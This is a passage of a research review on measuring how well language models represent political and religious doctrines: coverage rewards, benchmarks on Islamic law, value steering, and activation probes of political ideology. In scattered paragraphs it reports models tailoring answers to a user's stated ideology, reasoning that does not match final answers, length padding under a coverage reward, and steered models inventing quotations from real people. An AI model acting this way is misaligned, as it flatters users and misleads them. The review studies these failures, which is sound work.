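A developer can also directly reward a model for covering more perspectives. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) had small models write several answers to each question. Each answer listed perspectives and then summarised them. A program that compares the meaning of sentences matched each listed perspective with at most one from a reference set. An answer could earn up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for avoiding duplicates and 0.2 for format. Training then made answers that scored above the average for their question more likely.

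The main measure was how strongly a separate classifier judged that an answer expressed the reference perspectives, on a scale from 0 to 100. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 21 before training and 47 after. Asking the untrained model for a range of perspectives raised its score only to 27, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39 when asked the same way. The gains were smaller on an adapted version of OvertonBench, which used another Gemini model as the judge. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.43 on it, the untrained model scored 0.34 when asked for a range of views, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.44. Because the judge changed, these scores aren't comparable with the human ones. On the political questions, one of the smaller models improved only from 0.26 to 0.27.

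When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for avoiding duplicates, the model's answers kept getting longer, which they interpret as padding to increase coverage. Restoring the reward stopped the growth, but the reward doesn't address validity, because a view that nobody holds also counts as unique. Model B from the invented country could earn full marks for both coverage and uniqueness.

The reference perspectives are also a weak substitute for adherents. Fu and colleagues call them human, but ChatGPT wrote the originals and people reviewed them. They acknowledge that the perspectives may favour the values of majority groups. The training therefore shows that a developer can teach a small model to produce a wider range of views, but not that people who hold those views would recognise them.

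### Religious views that never come up

A model can represent a view well when asked about it and still leave it out when the user doesn't name it. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 questions on topics such as grief, marriage, honesty and the meaning of life. None mentioned religion. An answer got full credit for any reference to a religion, a religious practice such as prayer, or a religious leader. Across 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, only about 8 percent of answers got credit.

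This figure overstates how rarely models mention religion in everyday advice. Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions, had 1,125 Americans rate whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, and kept the 150 questions where these expectations differed most from the models' answers. The full set provides better evidence. Its average rating was close to "maybe", and the correlation between people's expectations and the models' behaviour was only 0.26, so models were not much more likely to mention religion where people expected it.

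Leaving out a view is not always a mistake. One of the 150 questions asks how old the universe is, and Wingate and colleagues count the answer "13.8 billion years" as an omission because it leaves out creation narratives. Overton pluralism doesn't require these, since the question has a correct answer. The case for counting an omission is stronger when someone asks what to do after a year of mistakes, because confession and repentance are established answers to that problem. Even here the scoring is debatable, since GPT-5.4's answer got no credit although it suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor".

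It is also unclear which subjects are most affected. Wingate and colleagues conclude that models mention religion more readily in abstract questions about death or truth than in practical ones about grief or marriage. However, their results section reports that models mentioned religion more on questions about grief and less on those about ethics and the meaning of life.

*POW* (2025) gave models writing tasks and placed the results on the Political Compass, which has an economic axis and an axis from authoritarian to libertarian. Most models rarely expressed views from the authoritarian left or the liberal right. The study doesn't show whether the models can't express these views or can but don't. To find out, researchers would have to ask for the views explicitly and have adherents judge the results.

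### Who speaks for a framework?

Adherents can settle whether an account of their view is accurate only if it is clear who counts as an adherent. Anthropic has adopted the Ideological Turing Test as a goal for Claude, and anyone who applies it to a foreign doctrine has to choose which adherents will judge the account.

Adherents of the same doctrine often disagree. Iranian loyalists who consider the rank of *mujtahid* essential for the Leader would reject a statement of the doctrine that left it out. Those who supported Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment before he had the credentials might reject one that required it. If 70 adherents rated an answer 5 and 30 rated it 2, the average would be 4.1, and the answer would pass OvertonBench's cutoff if they were treated as one group. Grouping the adherents by their votes first would show two views, only one of which the answer covers.

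Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it, which may be why models so often missed the largest group. A fixed cutoff then penalises the model for disagreement among the judges. Brand and colleagues' criterion avoids this problem by comparing a statement with what real adherents wrote and having the same judges assess both.

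A government's doctrine and its citizens' beliefs need different judges. A Communist Party theorist can say whether a model has stated the case in a government white paper correctly, but has no special authority on what a shopkeeper in Chengdu believes. Likewise, the model may still have stated the white paper's case correctly if the shopkeeper says the answer doesn't represent her. Wu and Bodhwani propose a separate reference set of views for each group, so a model could pass with the theorists and fail with the public. Finding honest judges is harder, because fear can distort the answers of people still living in the country, as it does in surveys, and emigrants can speak freely but may differ from the people who stayed.

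Adherents may also prefer a flattering account to an accurate one. Under Brand and colleagues' criterion, a statement passes if adherents agree with it at least as much as with their own side's arguments. Suppose they agree with 70 percent of what other adherents write and 95 percent of what a model writes. The model passes, but it may have dropped the claims that divide adherents or embarrass them. Evaluators should therefore investigate scores well above the human baseline as well as those below it. They should also treat adherents as authorities only on how their view is justified. A supporter of the Islamic Republic can say why he thinks the Guardian Council should screen laws, but his agreement with a description of how the Council behaves is not evidence that the description is accurate.

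A model's account of a doctrine may depend on who is asking. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that ten models shifted their stance toward the user's on political topics. When questions contained a premise favouring one side, answers to the two sides' versions differed by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale. Of the biographical details users gave, stated ideology had the largest effect. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models also covered fewer of a crowd's views once a user revealed a belief. An adherent who identifies himself as one before asking about his doctrine may therefore get a more agreeable account than a student would. Evaluators can avoid this by generating the answers without giving the model any information about the judges who will rate them.

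People who have left a movement may know its arguments better than most members. One reader replied to Caplan's post that he had been a socialist before becoming a libertarian, and could still articulate the socialist case but would have trouble making it persuasive. Former members can help write hard questions and notice what a statement of the movement's views leaves out. But they shouldn't have the final say on whether it expresses what adherents believe, because they may have left because of a claim that those who stayed never accepted.

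Some dissenters are also adherents. Hossein-Ali Montazeri, a senior cleric, helped write the guardianship of the jurist into Iran's constitution and was Khomeini's designated successor until the two fell out in 1989. He later argued that the jurist should supervise the state instead of governing it. A panel of serving officials might reject his version as a betrayal of the doctrine, and a panel of secular exiles might see little difference between his version and the official one. An accurate account would include both versions and identify who holds each. An evaluator can check this only by including clerics who agree with Montazeri on the panel.

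## Reasoning from the premises of a framework the model does not hold

A model that can state a doctrine in terms its adherents accept may still fail on a case they never discussed. To work out what the doctrine implies, the model has to find the relevant premises, apply them to the case, and keep its default values out of the argument.

### A referendum on the Leader

Suppose that in a referendum, 70 percent of Iranian voters ask the Leader to resign, even though everyone agrees that he is just and knows the law. Does Khomeini's argument require the Leader to resign? Khomeini gave his lectures before the Islamic Republic existed, so a model has to work out the answer from his premises.

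1. Only God may legislate, and every age needs a government to carry out God's law. The right to govern therefore comes from that law. A model slips back to liberal premises if it writes that the Leader governs on behalf of the voters, because this makes their consent the source of his authority.
2. Whoever carries out the law has to know it and be just. Here a model could slip by adding public acceptance as a further qualification, which a liberal reader might not even notice.
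3. The vote shows what people want. It changes neither the Leader's knowledge nor his justice, so he still qualifies. A model could slip by treating the result as proof that he is unjust, although the case says he isn't.
4. The Leader may therefore stay. But since justice is a condition of the office, he would have to go if he became unjust, even with 70 percent of voters behind him. The likely mistake at this point isn't a liberal one. A model that takes the doctrine for plain authoritarianism will say that he can stay whatever he does.

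Varying the case shows which premises a model is using.

| The Leader | Khomeini's premises | Rule by consent | Plain authoritarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just and learned, popular | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Just and learned, unpopular | Stays | Goes | Stays |
| Unjust, popular | Goes | Stays | Stays |
| Unjust, unpopular | Goes | Goes | Stays |

An evaluator who asked only about an unpopular but qualified Leader couldn't distinguish a model that applies Khomeini's premises from one that always answers that the ruler stays in office. Asking about an unjust but popular Leader would reveal the difference, because only the second model would keep him in office.

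Whether the model has made a mistake also depends on which text it is reasoning from. Iran's constitution makes public opinion a guide for the state, so a cleric could argue from it that the Assembly of Experts, which can dismiss the Leader, ought to take the vote seriously. A model that says so makes a mistake if the user asked about Khomeini's lectures, but not if the user asked about the constitution.

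### Tests on Islamic law

Khomeini's argument is largely legal. Islamic law is a good source of evidence on this kind of reasoning because jurists have recorded its rules, reasons and disagreements for over a thousand years. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 718 questions in 13 task types. An expert in Islamic law drew the material from 38 texts and seven schools of law. These include Khomeini's own school, Twelver Shia, and a legal manual he wrote. An LLM judge compared each answer with a reference answer.

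The best model, GPT-5, answered 68 percent correctly when the prompt included worked examples. Its results by difficulty were uneven.

| Difficulty | Typical tasks | Questions | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Name a book's author, school or century; say whether it covers a concept | 509 | 76% |
| Moderate | List the conditions for a valid contract; compare two rules | 112 | 54% |
| High | Explain the reason for a rule; apply a rule to new facts | 97 | 65% |

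These percentages give every task type equal weight, so five questions comparing schools count as much as 267 about whether a book covers a concept. Counting every question equally would raise GPT-5's total to 77 percent, but that would overstate its ability, because even the weakest model, a small Llama, got 98 percent of the 267 right. The Llama identified a book's school correctly only about a quarter of the time, so it had probably learned that the answer to the concept questions was usually yes.

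Elmahjub and colleagues explain the dip in the middle by the kind of knowledge each task needs. A model can discuss why the Hanafi school forbids selling one debt for another using general ideas about risk and usury. Listing the conditions for a valid contract in a particular manual requires knowledge of that manual, and a model without it tends to make up plausible conditions. This explanation is reasonable, but the scoring may also contribute to the dip. A long explanation can give four reasons and match the reference on two, whereas a list of conditions leaves less room for extra material.

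The high scores therefore aren't strong evidence that the models derived their answers. The judge scored only the final answers, because the dataset contains no reference reasoning to compare a model's steps with. In the task closest to the referendum case, models apply a rule to new facts, such as deciding whether a law against selling what one doesn't own forbids someone from selling a car he plans to buy next week. The task has only 12 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 10 right without worked examples and 7 with them, while GPT-5 got 9 and 6. With so few questions, the 95 percent interval around 10 correct answers runs from about 55 to 95 percent, so these results can't show which model reasons better.

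Another 51 of the 718 questions contain a false premise. One asks how a Hanafi book exemplifies the methods of the Maliki school, and another says that a marriage needs four male witnesses and asks what happens if only three attend. When the prompt included worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each challenged 47 of the 51. GPT-5 accepted 18 percent of the false premises, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86 percent. Five of the nine models accepted more than 40 percent, although the abstract says six. The worked examples raised the average acceptance rate from 37 to 41 percent.

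A model that accepts such false premises would be a poor guide for a student who asks, "Since Khomeini thought the Leader needs a popular majority, what happens after a lost referendum?" But 45 of the 51 questions contain an error about a book's school, author or period, and only six contain an error about a rule. The questions therefore test what a model knows about the books better than they test whether it will correct a user's mistake about the content of a doctrine.

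*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar et al., 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic. Overall scores ranged from 40 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo to 94 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. About 6,000 of the questions are about the text of the Quran and the recorded sayings of the Prophet. Another 3,200 test knowledge of Islamic law, and scores on those ranged from 45 to 89 percent. Some of the law questions are supposed to require several steps of reasoning, but the published example asks for the Shafi'i school's exception to its disapproval of writing on graves. A model that remembers the exception (scholars' graves) can answer without reasoning.

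Neither benchmark includes questions about who may rule. IslamicLegalBench covers contracts, family law, property, torts, crime and finance. A third of IslamicMMLU's legal questions are about prayer, and most of the others concern family life, ethics, purification and pilgrimage. Criminal law comes closest to government, since it includes punishments that a state enforces, but it makes up only 5 percent of those questions. IslamicMMLU also covers only Sunni law, so it leaves out the tradition behind Iran's doctrine. A high score on either test is evidence that a model knows some of the law Khomeini argued from, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model could handle the referendum.

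### Falling back on one school of law

A model that reasons about Islamic law can also drift toward a particular school. IslamicMMLU tests for this with a further 800 questions in which every option is correct according to one of the four Sunni schools. A model with no preference should pick each school about 200 times. If $O_i$ is the number of times it picks school $i$, the size of the imbalance is

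$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{(O_i-200)^2}{200}.$$

Gemini 3 Flash was almost perfectly balanced, with a $\chi^2$ of 0.32. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6 percent of the time, or about 285 times, so its $\chi^2$ would be at least about 48, even if it split its other answers evenly. Yet Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5, with a $\chi^2$ of 16, showed a significant preference after they corrected for testing 26 models. The GPT-5.1 percentage and this claim can't both be right if each model answered all 800 questions, so it is unclear which models have a real bias.

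The even split is also a questionable baseline. In one question, a previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian. The marriage is valid in the Hanafi option and invalid in the other three, which differ slightly in wording. A model that treats the marriage as invalid has to choose among those three, and its choice may depend more on the wording than on a preference for any school.

Even if a model does prefer one school, it may still be able to reason from another when asked. IslamicMMLU tests this separately with 820 questions that name a school and ask for its ruling. Abdelaal and colleagues found that models sometimes gave another school's ruling on such questions. For a Maliki user, this failure is more serious than a default preference for another school, because naming the school didn't prevent it. A model would make a similar error if it were told to reason from Khomeini's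 lectures but argued from the consent of the governed.

### Predicting a dissent

Researchers can use American court cases to measure how often models fall back on a default answer. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 110 Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent that gave opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question. Each model read a judge's earlier opinions and rated them on 14 scales, such as whether judges should follow a law's text or its purpose. The model then used the averaged ratings and the facts of a new case to predict the judge's answer, without being told the judge's name or whether the judge had dissented.

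| Average of ten models | Without the judge's profile | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about the majority's judge | 90.9% | 82.9% |
| Correct about the dissenting judge | 9.1% | 40.6% |
| Overall | 50% | 61.7% |

Without a profile, the models nearly always gave the Court's own answer, which Zheng and colleagues attribute mostly to recall. Overall accuracy in this condition has to be 50 percent, because the prompt is identical for both judges and their answers are opposite. With the profile, the models got many more dissents right and lost a little accuracy on the majority, which raised overall accuracy above 50 percent. Random changes to their answers would not have raised it, so the profiles gave the models useful information.

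Even so, the models usually sided with the majority when the profile belonged to a dissenter. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did best on dissents, getting 57 percent right, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 36 percent. Some of these errors may not come from the model falling back on a default. A judge's vote doesn't follow strictly from 14 numbers, and judges sometimes depart from their own philosophy, so a model could reason correctly from the profile and still miss the vote. A model might also recognise a well-known judge from the profile and remember the vote, which would make its score too high. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

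Models did comparatively well at describing the philosophy in an opinion. Law-trained annotators agreed with each other's ratings 69 percent of the time, and the models agreed with them nearly as often. Here, too, stating a view seems easier than applying it, although the two tasks are too different to compare the percentages directly. The study covers only American law, where both sides of a case accept the same constitution, so a model can argue for a dissenter without leaving liberal premises behind.

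### Steering a model toward a value

Tests of steerable pluralism give a model a perspective and check whether its answer fits that perspective. In the Value Kaleidoscope task, the model is given a situation and a value, and it classifies the value as supporting the action, opposing it or doing neither. For example, the situation might be "stealing food to feed orphans" and the value might be "the right to life". The dataset has about 31,000 situations and 218,000 situation-value pairs.

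Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, used this task to test whether written reasoning helps. They trained a small Llama model in several ways. They also gave its reasoning to a Claude model, which saw the situation but not the value, and checked whether Claude reached the same answer.

| Method | Correct answers | Reasoning leads to the model's answer |
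|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without further training | 62.4% | 77.1% |
| Training on answers only | 77.1% | No reasoning |
| Training on human-written reasoning | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| Training on another model's reasoning | 76.9% | 89.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 77.3% |

The reinforcement learning gave the model one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. This training produced the most accurate answers, but the reasoning matched them no better than before. On a second dataset, about the opinions of American groups, the match between reasoning and answers fell from 79 to 70 percent.

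The mismatches don't necessarily mean that the written reasoning is a pretence. Zhang and colleagues read 20 of the mismatched examples, and all of them considered more than one side, with phrases like "on the other hand". Claude may have been unable to tell which side was stronger. But reasoning that leaves the verdict open is of limited use to someone who wants to learn how Khomeini's premises lead to a verdict, even if the final answer is correct.

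Value Kaleidoscope also tests one value at a time, whereas a doctrine has to rank conflicting values. A model could correctly label respect for voters as supporting the Leader's resignation and fidelity to God's law as not requiring it, but it would still need Khomeini's ranking of the two values to reach his verdict.

Strength matters too, because an answer can endorse the right value far too weakly or strongly. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, measured the strength of 32 values in the answers of ten models. Asking a model directly for a score proved unreliable. When several models scored the same texts, some gave positive scores and others negative ones in 48 percent of cases. Ranking the texts against each other reduced this to 29 percent. Kim and colleagues therefore had a judge rank each answer among five reference texts whose strength they had already estimated. They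 assumed that text $i$ beats text $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ above } j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}},$$

where $\theta$ is how strongly a text expresses the value. They estimated the answer's $\theta$ from three such rankings and converted it to a scale from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to 10 (strongly supports it).

Instructions moved Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a lot in both directions. Claude 4 Sonnet and Microsoft's Phi-4 moved much less, and stayed near their defaults when told to reject values like benevolence. Some values were also harder to move than others. Conformity hardly changed in any direction, which could make it harder to represent doctrines that require obedience.

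Kim and colleagues also gave models five values at once, some to support and some to reject. The value marked for strong support dominated the answers, which mostly expressed the rejected values more weakly rather than opposing them. If this also happens with political doctrines, a model told to give public consent no role in choosing a ruler might still give it a small one, which could change the verdict in the referendum case.

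### Movement and fidelity

Kim and colleagues' main measure is the steered score minus the default score. It shows how far a model moved, but it involves no human target, so it can't show whether the model moved to the right place. A measure of fidelity has to include the people whose view the model is supposed to represent:

$$\Delta = D(\text{default},\ \text{human target}) - D(\text{steered},\ \text{human target}).$$

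Here $D$ is any suitable distance, such as the difference between two average scores or the Wasserstein distance between two sets of answers. A positive $\Delta$ means the instruction brought the model closer to the target. Wedgwood and colleagues used a measure like this to compare models' survey forecasts with the models' defaults.

Suppose supporters of clerical rule in an invented country average 3 for obedience to authority on the scale from −10 to 10. Two models score −2 by default, so both start 5 points away.

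| | Default | Steered | Movement | Distance after steering | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Model B | −2 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 5 − 6 = −1 |

Model B moved almost three times as far as Model A and ended up further from the supporters than it started. It would still rank first on a test that measured only how far each model moved. Its answers would portray people who value obedience moderately as people who value almost nothing else. Researchers found the same kind of exaggeration when models imitated survey respondents.

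A large $\Delta$ can also be misleading. A model that starts 10 points away and ends 5 points away has a $\Delta$ of 5, better than Model A's, even though it still describes the supporters badly. Evaluators should report the remaining distance alongside the improvement. They also need a target that fits the question. An average score for obedience may be enough to check a description of what supporters value, but the referendum case has to be checked against the verdict that people who know the doctrine would reach.

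### Right answers reached by the wrong process

Both distances in $\Delta$ compare answers, so a model can do well on them without using the framework. Suppose a model has to say in 100 cases whether a Leader may stay in office. In 90 of them, the qualified Leaders are popular and the unqualified ones are unpopular. In the other ten, the reverse is true. A model that bases its answers only on popularity will get 90 cases right, although popularity has no weight under Khomeini's premises.

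Weller and Barkett's comparison of weights can expose this. If $\beta_F$ lists the framework's weights for the features of a case and $\beta_M$ lists the model's, their similarity is

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\beta_F\cdot\beta_M}{\lVert\beta_F\rVert\,\lVert\beta_M\rVert}.$$

If the features are knowledge, justice and popularity, Khomeini's weights could be (1, 1, 0). The model that follows popularity has weights (0, 0, 1), so its similarity to Khomeini's weights is 0 even though it is 90 percent accurate. A model that weights all three features equally has a similarity of 0.82, so it mostly follows the doctrine but adds the liberal premise from the second step.

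There is limited evidence that this happens in practice. Weller and Barkett found similar accuracy despite different weights only in the German credit decisions, where the models' accuracy was close to chance. In the decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, similarity of weights correlated with accuracy at 0.85. Testing how a model reaches its answers matters most when a shortcut usually gives the same answer as the framework, as in the invented set of 100 cases.

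To correct the models, Weller and Barkett also told them how heavily the organisation weighted each feature. On the court cases, this raised GPT-5.4-nano's similarity from −0.21 to about 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from −0.06 to about 0.63. So some models can adopt a framework's priorities if the prompt states them explicitly. But on the credit cases, no model's similarity exceeded 0.21, partly because models tended not to adopt the weight the bank had given to applicants' sex, marital status and status as foreign workers. A user might welcome this, but it makes the model a less accurate guide to how the bank decided.

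Telling a model about its own errors was riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast originally approved 37.5 percent of the credit applicants. When told that it had approved fewer than the bank, it approved 99.5 percent. Like Model B, it moved in the requested direction but went much too far.

The method's weights summarise a pattern in a model's verdicts, but learning how the model computes those verdicts requires examining its internal activations. The method also needs many decided cases. Nobody has a record of verdicts under the guardianship of the jurist comparable to the court's or the bank's, so experts would have to write and decide the cases.

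### Leninist and Confucian cases

None of these benchmarks tests reasoning within Leninist or Confucian political thought. Zheng and colleagues warn that their 14 scales may not suit Chinese law, and Kim and colleagues' extension to Chinese and to Buddhist values still measures how strongly an answer expresses a value. Testing whether a model can derive conclusions from a doctrine would require new cases, written and marked by people who know that doctrine.

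A question about Leninism could describe a party member who argues against a policy at a meeting, loses the vote, and then gets a call from a newspaper. Under the principle of democratic centralism, members may disagree while the party is deciding but have to support the decision afterwards. A model with liberal premises would wrongly conclude that she may criticise the policy in the newspaper, and one that equates Leninism with obedience would wrongly conclude that she should have kept quiet at the meeting.

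A Confucian question could be about an official who receives an order he believes is wrong. According to the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a minister should remonstrate with a ruler who errs, so plain obedience is again a tempting but wrong answer. Confucian thinkers have disagreed about what he should do if the ruler ignores him, so the markers would have to accept more than one answer to that part and require the model to identify whose view it is following.

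The experts should also grade each step of the reasoning. In the referendum case, a model could say that the Leader may stay because the country needs order. An evaluator who checked only the verdict would count that as correct, but an expert who graded each of the four steps would see that the model had used none of Khomeini's premises.

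## How political outlooks are encoded inside a model

When a model answers as a supporter of clerical rule, its text doesn't show whether it is also computing its usual judgments. To find out, researchers examine the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and choosing the next word.

### Probes and steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a vector, for every word. Layers also contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and each head produces its own vector.

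A *linear probe* is a simple predictor fitted to these vectors. If $x$ is an activation and $y$ is a label, such as how conservative a politician is, the probe predicts

$$\hat y = \theta^\top x,$$

which means that it multiplies each number in $x$ by a weight and adds up the results. One common method chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i-\theta^\top x_i)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

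where the second term discourages large weights. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations. *Steering* adds a multiple of that direction while the model is writing:

$$x' = x+\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the usual spread of the activations, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push and which way it goes.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, $x=(1,2)$, and the probe's weights are $(0.5,-0.2)$. The probe's output is 0.1. Adding the weights to the activation gives $(1.5,1.8)$, which raises the output to 0.39. Steering along a probe's direction always changes its output, so researchers also have to check whether the model's text changes.

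### A left–right direction from American politics

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a liberal–conservative direction in three small models that are now old. They prompted each model to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, almost all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They recorded the activations just before the model began each statement, and fitted a separate probe to every attention head to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. Political scientists calculate this score from legislators' votes, and it runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

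The researchers fitted the probes on half of the politicians and tested them on the other half. The probe on the best head in each model ranked the politicians much as DW-NOMINATE does, with correlations of about 0.85 to 0.86. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15. More flexible predictors did about as well as linear ones, which suggests that a single direction captures most of what a head encodes about ideology.

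The models could have memorised the voting scores, so Kim and colleagues applied the same probes to 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated with ratings from politically balanced panels at 0.72 to 0.80. Memorised voting scores can't explain this, but an outlet's reputation as liberal or conservative could.

The researchers then steered the models while the models wrote about nine issues. GPT-4o rated the 1,134 essays from liberal to conservative, after its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten people. When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between steering strength and the essay's slant was 0.61 for Llama and about 0.4 for the other two models. Steering worked more reliably on immigration and abortion than on free speech, and very strong steering made the text incoherent. The direction therefore affects what the models write, but steering along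 it gives only loose control.

### Partisan tweets and invented quotations

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on politicians' writing instead of their names. She ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes at every layer to predict the writer's party. The probe she chose, at layer 18, had an AUC of 0.945, which means it would score a random tweet by a Republican as more Republican than a random tweet by a Democrat 94.5 percent of the time.

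When asked directly for the writer's party, the model was right only 64.4 percent of the time. The probe's average readings for the two parties were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the readings follow bell curves of equal width and the parties tweet equally often, that gap would correspond to classifying roughly 83 percent of tweets correctly with the best cutoff. The model's activations therefore seem to contain considerably more information about party than its answers do. Some of the difference may come from the probe's training on labelled tweets, which the model didn't get when asked.

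Tam also steered the model as it completed 150 political prompts. When steered left, it wrote that "Medicare for All" would be more equitable and effective. Steering it right produced a quotation in which a Republican congressman called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers, but Tam could not trace the quotation to him. Other completions also attributed invented statements to real people. Steering is therefore a poor way to get a faithful account of a doctrine, since a model steered toward Khomeini's outlook might invent quotations from clerics.

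Steering didn't always move the text in the expected direction. Steering left and steering right both produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. When the topic was enlarging the Supreme Court, which some Democrats have proposed, steering left produced a warning attributed to Barack Obama that it would be a grave threat to democracy. Tam presents examples and recurring patterns, but doesn't report how often the completions moved in the intended direction.

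She also tried *ablation*, which removes the partisan part of an activation. If $\omega$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is $x-(\omega^\top x)\,\omega$. This produced neutral text on some prompts, but on others the text still leaned left or right, possibly because the model encodes partisanship along several directions and ablation removed only one.

Tam concludes that models infer a user's party and tailor their answers to it, but her steering experiment doesn't establish this because she added the partisan direction herself. Testing the claim would require having users reveal their politics, then checking whether that direction becomes active and whether ablating it stops the tailoring.

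### Steering in other languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave seven models the Political Compass questionnaire in 14 languages. They steered only one of those models, Llama 3.1 8B, in five languages. To find the direction for each head, they averaged its activations on conservative texts and on liberal texts, all in English, and took the difference:

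$$v=\frac{\mu_{\text{lib}}-\mu_{\text{con}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{lib}}-\mu_{\text{con}}\rVert}.$$

Adding this direction to a quarter of the model's heads shifted its answers in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The model therefore seems to represent some political content similarly across languages.

But steering also produced more unusable answers in Turkish, Romanian and French. At the main setting, pushing the Turkish answers toward the liberal side raised the number of unusable ones from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62, leaving fewer than half of the statements with a valid answer. Gurgurov and colleagues also acknowledge that the questionnaire is Western-centric. A shift in the answers doesn't show that the English direction matches the divisions in Turkish politics, such as the one over the role of religion in the state.

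### Information a model doesn't need

A probe can find information that has nothing to do with the model's task. In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) asked models to reverse the letters of American politicians' names. The task requires no knowledge of politics, yet probes could predict each politician's ideology fairly well. The table gives the correlation for the best head in each condition.

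| Probe's target and the model's task | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress 2019–2021, write a statement | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Congresses 1999–2005, write a statement | 0.83–0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80–0.81 |
| European Parliament 1999–2004, write a statement | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Congress 2019–2021, reverse the name | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

In all three models, probes predicted an American's ideology from the spelling task better than they predicted a European's from a political task. A high correlation may therefore mean only that the model associates a name with a party. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the answer changes. Even then, the result may hold for only one kind of task. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) found that directions learned from DW-NOMINATE scores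 generalised well to detecting political bias, but less well to simulating votes.

The European result also helps show how far the American findings extend. The correlations were lower for Europe even though Nourji trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament instead of reusing an American direction. The age of the data isn't the main cause, because the American results were almost as strong for the same years. A possible explanation is that European legislators probably appear less often in English training text. The heads that worked best for Europe were mostly the ones that worked best for the United States, so the models may encode both kinds of politics in partly the same places, though the directions can differ even within the same head.

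### What changes when a model adopts a viewpoint

These studies treat a political outlook as a fixed direction. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested this assumption in *Persona Perspectives*. They told eight open models to respond as an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican, and recorded the models' activations for 9,493 common words. They also built 33 axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, each from the average difference between ten pairs of opposite words.

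Without a persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis in the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, was unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis. With a liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" also tended to be closer to "good" (a correlation of 0.75), and with a conservative persona the same was true of words closer to "conservative" (0.79). The personas also changed the relations between other axes, and these changes were similar in all eight models. They resembled the differences between simpler word models that Kozlowski and colleagues trained separately on liberal and conservative texts.

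To check whether these relations affect the model's answers, researchers steered the model along one axis while it rated words on another. The relations under the active persona predicted the effects of steering better than those under the opposite persona did (for example, correlations of 0.74 and 0.57 for the conservative persona). This makes it less likely that the rearrangement has no effect on the model's answers.

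They also trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, using only uncontroversial examples and no persona. The probes stayed accurate on such examples under both personas, although one truth probe's accuracy fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative one. But on contested claims, their outputs shifted toward the persona's views. For factual claims that liberals usually endorse, one probe gave a median probability of truth of 86 percent without a persona, 98 percent under the liberal persona, and well below 50 percent under the conservative persona.

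### Does the model keep a separate assessment?

It would be easy to conclude that a model loses its own assessment when it takes on a role. But the probes can't establish this, because their training examples didn't separate the model's assessment from the speaker's. Let $m$ be the model's own assessment of a claim and $s$ the assessment of whoever it is speaking as. A probe might read any mixture of the two:

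$$\text{reading}=a\,m+(1-a)\,s.$$

Without a persona, and on uncontroversial claims, $m$ and $s$ are the same, so every value of $a$ fits the training data equally well. Under a persona, $s$ changes on contested claims, and the probe's reading changes with it. This could happen because $m$ changed too, or because the probe was measuring $s$ all along and the model encodes $m$ elsewhere.

The probes' stability on ordinary facts doesn't settle the question either, because a conservative Republican also believes those facts. The main model rarely denied climate change even when playing a conservative, but that is inconclusive too. It may have kept a judgment separate from the role, or it may just have played the role badly.

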